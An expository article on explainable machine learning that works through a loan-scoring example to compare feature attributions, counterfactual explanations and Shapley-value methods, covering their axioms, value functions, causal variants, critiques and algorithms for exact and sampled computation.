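# Attribution and counterfactual explanations in machine learning: methods, guarantees and evaluation

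## What attributions and counterfactuals explain

Explainable machine learning studies methods for finding out why a trained model produced a given output. Banks, hospitals and employers use models that even experts struggle to understand, and the people who build, check or are affected by these models often want a reason for their outputs. The two dominant forms of explanation are attributions and counterfactuals. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving how much each feature contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different decision. Because both resemble ordinary reasons, people can easily infer more from them than they contain.

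### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A model here is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), called the score. Features are measured properties of a case, such as a person's income or the pixels of a photograph. People usually turn the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold t. A bank, for example, grants a loan if f(x) ≥ t and refuses it otherwise. A model that chooses among many labels returns one score per label, and an explanation concerns one of those scores.

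A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but it has only a score estimated from the features on file. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three ways this can go wrong: the estimate may be inaccurate, the file may contain errors, and even a perfect estimate leaves some people who would have repaid on the wrong side of the threshold. Attributions and counterfactuals describe the function f, but they don't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

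### One refused applicant, two answers

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three features. Everyone starts with 20 points. Each €1,000 of yearly income adds 1 point, each €1,000 of savings adds 3, and each €1,000 of debt takes away 2. The threshold is 55. A woman applies with an income of €32,000, savings of €1,000 and debts of €6,000. She scores 20 + 32 + 3 − 12 = 43, and the bank refuses her. This example is invented and its formula is far simpler than most models in use, but it is enough to show how both kinds of explanation work.

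An attribution needs something to compare her with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. Their reason is that people who blame an outcome on a cause already have in mind how things would have gone without it. Take the bank's average applicant, who scores 62, as the baseline:

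| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Points per €1,000 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €32,000 | €34,000 | +1 | −2 |
| Savings | €1,000 | €6,000 | +3 | −15 |
| Debt | €6,000 | €5,000 | −2 | −2 |

The contributions add up to −19, the difference between 43 and 62. This property is called completeness. The bank can tell her that her low savings counted most against her.

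For a counterfactual, the bank looks for a small change that would have raised her score to 55. She is 12 points short and each €1,000 in savings earns 3 points, so the bank can tell her, "With €4,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. It also uses the example of a refused loan, where the applicant earned £30,000 and would have needed £45,000. Under its definition, a counterfactual holds every other variable constant and ideally changes as little as possible.

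The attribution doesn't tell her how much would have to change. She could work that out from the table here, because the formula is simple and every euro of savings counts the same, but in most models some euros count more than others. If savings earned a flat 3 points below €6,000 and 18 points from there on, her attribution for savings would still be −15, but an extra €4,000 would add no points.

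The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead an applicant who was only just approved, with an income of €40,000, savings of €2,000, debts of €5,000 and a score of 56, then income contributes −8, savings −3 and debt −2. The bank would now have to tell her that low income counted most, even though neither she nor the model has changed. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution relies on such assumptions and that whoever reports one should also report its assumptions.

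The counterfactual mainly leaves out the other ways of reaching 55, such as earning another €12,000 or having no debt. Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual can be too narrow and suggest offering several. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a feature's absence. For example, a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

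People also add their own assumptions to a counterfactual explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant whom a bank advises to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

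### One prediction or the whole model

The contributions in the table are a local explanation because they concern one woman. The rule that €1,000 of savings earns 3 points holds for every applicant, so it is part of a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. With a complicated model, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a feature may matter a great deal overall but hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse. To convey the model's overall behaviour, they show the user a small set of local explanations, chosen so that together they cover the most important features without repeating each other.

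The bank's formula is also a model designed to be readable. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put linear models, decision trees and sets of rules in this class. Neural networks and large collections of trees do not belong to it. Wachter and colleagues trained a network of only 40 neurons to predict law students' grades from three features, and even that had too many interdependent parts for anyone to convey its internal state easily. People explain such models post hoc, by computing an explanation after training. Many post-hoc methods only need to feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs, so they work on almost any model. However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it.

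Some researchers think the drawbacks of post-hoc explanations are too great. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to their use because they can be "misleading and often wrong". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most prominent criticism in the debate. Much of the disagreement is about whether a readable model has to be less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general trade-off between readability and accuracy, though they grant that simple models perform competitively on simpler problems. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If one of these near-optimal models is readable, choosing it sacrifices almost no accuracy.

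That argument seems strong for a loan file with a couple of dozen meaningful columns. It is much weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing to a person and a formula over pixels would be no easier to read than a network. Even a simple formula can be hard to interpret. When two features rise and fall together, their separate weights in a linear model are a poor guide to what each contributes, and nobody can take in a formula with hundreds of terms.

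### What people want explanations for

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that it often remains unclear what explanation algorithms are for. Researchers have proposed several purposes, which place different requirements on an explanation.

One use of attributions is debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. They then applied LIME, their method for fitting a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. The words that drove the predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about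 the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained after the researchers had removed many such features scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on unseen newsgroup posts would have selected the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

An auditor or a buyer may want to know whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, even if they cannot fix the model. In the best-known demonstration, from the same paper, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture drove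 the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the shift, but probably not most of it. Such explanations work best for faults that show up in a single picture. For systematic bias against a group, Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be a better tool than explanations of individual decisions.

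Another purpose of an explanation is to advise the person on recourse, a change she can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. Contestability is her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reviewed. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and asks how to change her situation, while someone contesting it believes it is mistaken and asks for evidence. A reason alone may not supply that evidence. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), an applicant told only "insufficient credit history" can't check whether the assessment is accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

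Finally, some people use explanations to learn about the data. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that developers could extract patterns from a trained network and write them into a separate system of rules. However, an attribution describes what the model responds to, which need not cause the outcome it predicts. For example, people with savings may repay loans more often because they have steady jobs. A model that gives higher scores to people with savings would then predict well, but its attributions would not be evidence that saving money makes anyone more likely to repay.

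An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. The refused applicant, for example, may have paid off her €6,000 debt last year without the bank updating its records. With the correct figure she would score 55, and the bank should have approved her. "With €4,000 more in savings you would have got the loan" is still true of the model. Following that advice would get her the loan, but she would have to save €4,000 for something she already qualified for. The explanation also gives her no grounds for a complaint, because it doesn't mention the debt.

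The attribution is no better. It puts debt at −2, far behind savings, because the average applicant owes nearly as much as the bank thinks she does. She needs a different counterfactual: "With no debt on file, you would have got the loan." She can't use it as advice, since she has no debt to pay off, but together with proof of repayment it shows that she should have got the loan. The bank's programmers would learn little from any of the three explanations, since the formula worked as they intended and the error was in the records.

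People can contest a decision because it was discriminatory, as well as because of errors in the file. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) likewise argue that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and a challenge to discrimination. Recourse has to involve features a person can change, while the features that matter for discrimination, such as race, gender and age, tend to be ones she cannot easily change. In their example, one more year of experience is the smallest change that would have got a man called Kenji hired, but he would also have been hired had he been white. They argue that he should be free to rely on that second fact even though it is not the minimal change. However, a company choosing which counterfactual to give him has no particular reason to choose that one.

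### From new methods to theorems

When people wrote a program's rules by hand, it could explain a conclusion simply by printing the rule it had applied. Models that learn from data have no such rules to print, and most methods now used to explain them date from 2016 and 2017. LIME came first, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) followed with SHAP, which brought several earlier methods into one framework. SHAP assigns credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. They derived it from axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the explanation's. Wachter and colleagues wrote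 for the people affected by decisions, and doubted that local approximations of a model were much use to anyone except programmers.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones to see whether the explanations changed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the explanations from some popular methods did not change, so they could not have reflected what the network had learned. Other researchers showed that a dishonest provider could manipulate explanations, and that different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task and the data, and that one of the criticized methods passed when the task was redesigned. Since about 2022,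 a larger share of the research has gone into checking such tests and proving what explanations can and cannot establish. For example, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the behaviour that the prediction alone leaves possible. They proved that SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative when the trees are shallow enough.

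## Shapley values: deciding what it means to leave a feature out

The bank in the loan example could work out each feature's contribution separately because its formula only added features up. In most models, the effect of one feature can also depend on the value of another. If savings earn extra points only for people with a steady income, it isn't obvious how many of those points belong to savings and how many to income. SHAP divides them using Shapley values, a rule for sharing a payoff that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Applying the rule to a model requires deciding what the model's output is when only some features are known, and most of the disagreement about SHAP is about that decision.

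### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all d features. A value function v gives a number v(S) for each set S of features, which stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty set ∅. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, meaning the change in output when i becomes known after the features in S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Features can arrive in d! orders, and |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them meet that condition. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of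 the two single features and 1/3 for the pair. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software usually has to sample them and accept some error.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Completeness requires the values to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set to get the same value. The dummy axiom requires a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero to get a value of zero. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

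Sarpong and Commey explain why the axioms allow only one way to assign values to players. After a shift that makes v(∅) zero, every value function is a weighted sum of games that each pay 1 if all members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside T get nothing by the dummy axiom, and members of T split the payoff equally by symmetry and completeness. Linearity then fixes the values for every other game.

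All four axioms are about the value function v, and none involves the model f. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for SHAP also takes v as given. So we have to choose v on other grounds before the axioms determine a unique attribution.

### Three value functions and one applicant

The simplest choice is a single baseline x′. To compute v(S), you keep the person's values for the features in S, take the rest from x′, and run the model once.

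The interventional value function replaces the single baseline with background data, such as a sample of past applicants. It draws the absent features from that sample without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The conditional value function draws the absent features only from cases that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise.

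Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 0.5a + 0.3ab, where a is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, b is 1 if they have savings, and each is 0 otherwise. The bank also records a feature c, which is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job contract and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use c, but c always equals a among the bank's applicants. Each feature is 1 with probability one half, and b is independent of the others. The average score is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. An applicant with all three features scores 0.8, so their attributions must sum to the difference, 0.475.

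| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| a | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| a, b | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a, c | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| b, c | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| a, b, c | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The columns differ only where c is known and a isn't. Under the interventional rule, knowing about the contract changes nothing, because the formula doesn't use it. Under the conditional rule, we can infer from the contract that the applicant has a steady income.

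Under the interventional rule, the marginal contribution of a is 0.325 when added to the empty set, 0.4 when added to b, 0.325 when added to c, and 0.4 when added to b and c together. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these average 0.3625. The same steps give 0.1125 for b and 0 for c. Under the conditional rule, a adds nothing once c is known, so its value is 0.325/3 + 0.4/6 = 0.175. The value of c is also 0.175, by symmetry, and b gets 0.125. Both sets of values sum to 0.475, but only the conditional rule gives c a nonzero value, even though c doesn't appear in the formula.

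*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional values are also an average of single-baseline values. In the example, the four kinds of past applicant are equally common. The applicant's values for a and b are 0.65 and 0.15 against someone with neither income nor savings, 0.8 and 0 against someone with savings only, 0 and 0.3 against someone with income only, and 0 and 0 against someone with both. The averages are again 0.3625 and 0.1125.

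### Sharing an interaction

Those numbers already include each feature's share of the term 0.3ab. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes how Shapley values can be read as dividend sharing. Each set of features has a dividend, the part of the payoff that appears only when the whole set is present, and the members of the set share it equally. Under the interventional rule, knowing a alone raises the expected score by 0.325 and knowing b alone raises it by 0.075. Knowing both raises it by 0.475, which is 0.075 more than the sum of the two effects. This extra 0.075 is the pair's dividend, and each feature gets half of it, which brings a to 0.3625 and b to 0.1125.

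The amount the features share depends on the baseline. If the baseline applicant has neither income nor savings, the pair's dividend is the full 0.3, and each feature gets 0.15. If the baseline applicant has a steady income but no savings, all 0.3 goes to savings. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, so it is a convention about credit and adds no information about the model. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, keeps interactions visible by scoring sets of features as well as single ones. Applied to pairs under the interventional rule, it would give 0.325 for income, 0.075 for savings and 0.075 for the two together.

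A purely additive model has no interactions to divide among features. Suppose f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each gᵢ depends only on feature i. Under the interventional rule, learning feature i replaces the average of gᵢ with its actual value and leaves every other term unchanged. The feature's marginal contribution is therefore gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)] regardless of which other features are known, so its Shapley value is the same quantity. Plotting this value against the feature for many people recovers gᵢ exactly, apart from a vertical shift. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends this link by showing that suitable value functions correspond to ways of splitting any model into main effects and interactions.

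Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a linear model the value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its difference from the average. The refused applicant's attribution table follows this formula, which gives 3 points × (1 − 6) = −15 points for savings.

When features are correlated, the additive result holds only under the interventional rule or a single baseline. Chen and colleagues simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with normally distributed features that average zero, and explained its output when all three equal 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because knowing either feature changes the expected value of the other.

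### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated these by treating features as independent, which made them easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the approximation was the right definition. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Real features may cause one another, but the entered numbers cause the output, and you can change one entry without changing the rest. If you fix the entries in S, the expected output is exactly the interventional v(S). This justification doesn't require knowing how income, savings and contracts affect each other.

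The main objection to the interventional v is that computing it requires running the model on cases that don't exist. To find it for b and c, the bank has to score people with a permanent contract and no steady income, and there are none. This does no harm when the model is a known formula, but a trained model's output for such people could be almost anything, because its training data included none.

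*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives a case where excluding impossible combinations of features changes the explanation. A 35-year-old is refused a loan, and SHAP gives the largest attribution, +0.2299, to the applicant's life stage, "middle". The calculation includes the model's score for a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older", although age determines life stage in the data. When the researchers allowed only combinations that obey such rules, life stage got zero and age got the largest attribution. They computed every value exactly, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Their method excludes only combinations that break a definite rule, so it would still admit very unlikely ones.

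Conditional values avoid unrealistic inputs if the estimated distribution is accurate, but that distribution is hard to estimate, and any errors carry over into the attributions. Conditional values can also credit features the model does not use, so they depend on which unused features are included. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not among the four, but it received credit when they added it to the list of features to explain, and the credit of the others fell. In the loan example, removing c from the list would raise the conditional value of income from 0.175 to 0.3625 and lower that of savings from 0.125 to 0.1125.

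Some researchers consider credit for unused features an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the indirect influence debate. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but the model relies on a close substitute, an interventional value of zero for ethnicity is accurate but may falsely reassure people. A conditional value would reflect the link between ethnicity and the substitute, but it wouldn't show that the bank was discriminating, since any column correlated with a used feature can get credit the same way.

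Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the application, and offer two experiments. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order of their attributions. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with interventional values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is how much the predicted log odds fall when that feature is reset to the average. The test was therefore almost certain to favor interventional values.

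In the second experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. But they also found that an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, divides the credit among them without the help of conditional values. At least some of the advantage of conditional values therefore came from compensating for the choice of a lasso.

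### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional Shapley values can be true to the data and still be misleading about causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, yet judging by the conditional Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely.

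Breakfast gets importance because, once you know the reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less probable. A reading of 125 is typical of a healthy person with a carbohydrate intake of 100, and also of someone with diabetes who ate nothing. A good predictor should use breakfast this way, so the attribution is accurate about prediction, though not about causes. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating the other features as set by an outside intervention instead of observed, which leaves breakfast with no importance. Their method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, that includes the outcome as well as the features. It also assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the variables in the graph.

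Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, are based on interventions on a person's real features. The value v(S) is the expected output after changing the features in S and letting the effects spread to other features. Computing it requires a causal graph of the features. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed the same year, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They give up the symmetry axiom, but they require knowing only which features causally precede others.

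Suppose permanent contracts cause steady incomes. Giving someone a contract would then give them a steady income, so the causal values equal the conditional ones. Now suppose c instead records something a steady income causes, such as having a premium bank account. Opening the account wouldn't change anyone's income, so c's causal value is zero.

| Rule | Income (a) | Savings (b) | Unused feature (c) |
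|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.3625 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Causal, c causes a | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Causal, a causes c | 0.3625 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, c causes a | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Asymmetric, a causes c | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 |

The formula and the data are the same in every row. Since a and c are always equal, nobody could tell from this data which causes the other, however much of it they had. Anyone who reports causal or asymmetric values has to defend the assumed direction of causation on other grounds.

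### When irrelevant features rank first

Interventional and conditional values are equal when features are independent, but a different objection still applies. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any of its features were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

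One of their examples is a classifier that returns x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 together guarantee that result, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of x₃ is 0.125.

In that case the relevant features still have larger values, −0.25 and −0.375. The order can also reverse, as it does for a model in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The model has two binary features and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ alone guarantees it. The average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two contributions cancel, so x₁ gets 0, while the irrelevant x₂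 gets 0.25. A single baseline of (0, 0) still ranks x₂ higher, giving x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 1.

Such cases aren't limited to tiny models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also review examples with continuous models. It is much less clear how often this happens in deployed models.

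I would not call these values miscalculated, and neither do the critics.

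## Computing Shapley values and knowing the error

The loan example had three features, so computing exact Shapley values took eight evaluations of v, one for each set of known features, or coalition. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. To explain one prediction, a model that scores 1,000 cases a second would need 12 days with a single baseline and more than three years with 100 background cases. Software therefore either exploits the structure of the model or estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, and an estimate isn't much use unless you know roughly how far off it is.

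### Models with cheap exact values

For a linear model, each exact value takes one multiplication, as in the refused applicant's table. Exact values for decision trees also take little computation. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm treats a tree's output as a sum over its leaves, where each leaf adds its own number if the case reaches it and zero otherwise. By the linearity axiom, you can compute Shapley values for each leaf separately and add them up.

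Suppose you compare an applicant with a single baseline. Reaching a given leaf requires p features to take the applicant's value and q others to take the baseline's. If the tree outputs y at that leaf, the leaf adds y(p − 1)! q!/(p + q)! to the Shapley value of each of the p features and −y p!(q − 1)!/(p + q)! to that of each of the q features. The formula 0.5a + 0.3ab is a tree with three leaves: 0 without a steady income, 0.5 with income but no savings, and 0.8 with both. For an applicant with both and a baseline with neither, the 0.5 leaf gives income 0.25 and savings −0.25, and the 0.8 leaf gives each of them 0.4. The totals are 0.65 and 0.15, as before. Computation time grows with the number of leaves and the depth of the tree, not with 2^d. TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" version, which weights the two branches of a split by the proportion of training cases that took each. This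 version uses a different value function, so its exact Shapley values can differ from the single-baseline ones for the same tree.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) added tensor trains to the list of tractable models. A model with discrete inputs is equivalent to a table with one entry for every combination of inputs. A tensor network stores that table as many small tables that multiply together, and a tensor train arranges the small tables in a chain, one per feature. A coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size, so a running count along the chain is enough to determine the weight, and the sum over 2^d coalitions becomes a series of small matrix products. Parallel processors can compute these in time that grows with the square of log d. Decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models convert to tensor trains, so the result covers them too.

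### Where exact computation is hard

Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Earlier work had shown that the computation is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

The paper also covers binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks is already hard with one hidden layer, but for any fixed width it takes time polynomial in the number of features. Converting the network to a tensor train takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that must be on before a neuron fires. With R = 10, R^W is 100,000 for W = 5 and 10⁵⁰ for W = 50. The theorem shows that the difficulty comes from width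 rather than depth, but it doesn't make exact values practical to compute for a network of ordinary width.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on Shapley values using neural network verification, a set of techniques for bounding a network's output over a range of inputs. The algorithm bounds a feature's marginal contribution over a group of coalitions at once, multiplies the bounds by the group's total Shapley weight, and adds up the groups. If the resulting interval is too wide, it splits a group into the coalitions that contain some other feature and those that don't.

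In the loan example, income's marginal contribution lies between 0.325 and 0.4 over all coalitions, so its Shapley value does too. Splitting the coalitions on savings gives two groups, each with weight 1/2. Income always contributes 0.325 in one group and 0.4 in the other, so a single split yields the exact value, 0.3625. The running time can still be exponential, but the method handles much larger problems than enumeration. Researchers can also use its exact values to test faster estimators on neural networks.

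### Random orders and regression

Permutation sampling estimates the Shapley value directly from its definition, by averaging each feature's marginal contributions over random feature orders. For each order, you start with no features known, reveal them one at a time and record each change in v. This takes d + 1 evaluations of v and gives one marginal contribution per feature. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

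KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, treats the task as a regression. It looks for numbers φ₁, …, φ_d that sum to v(N) − v(∅) and minimize

Σ_S w(|S|) [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

Here C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s, and the outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one. The regression approximates v by a function that adds up one number for each feature in the coalition. With all coalitions included, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and solves the regression on those. Each evaluation then helps estimate all d values, whereas in permutation sampling it helps estimate at most two.

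Evaluating the complement of each sampled coalition, meaning the set of all the other features, greatly improves the estimates. In the loan example, the coalition {income} raises v from 0.325 to 0.65, so a regression on that coalition alone gives income 0.325. The complement, {savings, contract}, raises v by 0.075, which leaves 0.4 of the total 0.475 for income. The least-squares fit to both coalitions gives income 0.3625, the exact value. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact if features interact only in pairs and the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the fit.

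*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing also helps with more complicated models. Any v splits into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part can't distort the estimates.

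### Sampling coalition sizes evenly

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to w, which favours very small and very large ones. With 30 features, it draws a coalition of size 1 nearly eight times as often as one of size 15. This choice was sensible but unproven. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) samples coalitions by leverage score instead, a standard measure of how much each row of a regression affects the fit.

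Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has about 2^d rows, but in this problem they have a simple formula. Once you account for the fixed total, the leverage score of a coalition of size s is w(s) · s · (d − s), which simplifies to 1/C(d, s) because the last two factors cancel against those in w(s). The scores of all coalitions of a given size therefore sum to 1, so every size gets equal weight, as in the Shapley formula. To sample by leverage score, you pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then pick a random coalition of that size. Musco and Witter call the method Leverage SHAP and combine it with pairing and sampling without replacement.

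### Richer approximations

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both approximate v as a sum of individual feature effects, so they lose accuracy when features interact strongly. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow any approximation f whose Shapley values are quick to compute, such as an ensemble of trees. By linearity, the Shapley values of v equal those of f plus those of the error v − f. They compute the Shapley values of f exactly and estimate those of v − f by sampling. If f fits v well, the error is small, which keeps the sampling noise small.

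A flexible f will look too accurate on the coalitions used to fit it, which biases the correction. To avoid this, the method splits the sample into ten parts, fits f on nine, computes the correction on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Fitting one ensemble of trees on the whole sample is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error is typically 1.8 times larger.

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add interaction terms to the regression. A term for features 1 and 2 counts only when both are known. After the fit, each interaction's coefficient is shared equally among its members. They prove that with enough coalitions the estimates converge to the true Shapley values, whichever interactions are included. They also prove that paired KernelSHAP already gives the same estimates as paired PolySHAP with every two-way term, so the gains come from three-way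 terms, and 60 features have 34,220 of those. OddSHAP, the estimator in the paper on odd and even parts, uses trees to find the few interactions that matter and puts only the odd-order ones into the regression.

### How many evaluations a guarantee requires

A sampling guarantee involves a tolerance ε and a probability δ of failing to meet it. For Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations on the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) is enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

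‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

Here φ is the list of true Shapley values, φ̂ is the list of estimates, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The number γ measures how far v is from additive. It is the squared error of the best additive fit divided by the squared size of that fit, computed with the weights above and after removing the part that the fixed total determines. In the loan example γ is about 0.04, so ε = 0.1 would keep the squared error of the estimates below 0.4% of ‖φ‖². In practice γ is unknown, because computing it requires evaluating v on all 2^d coalitions.

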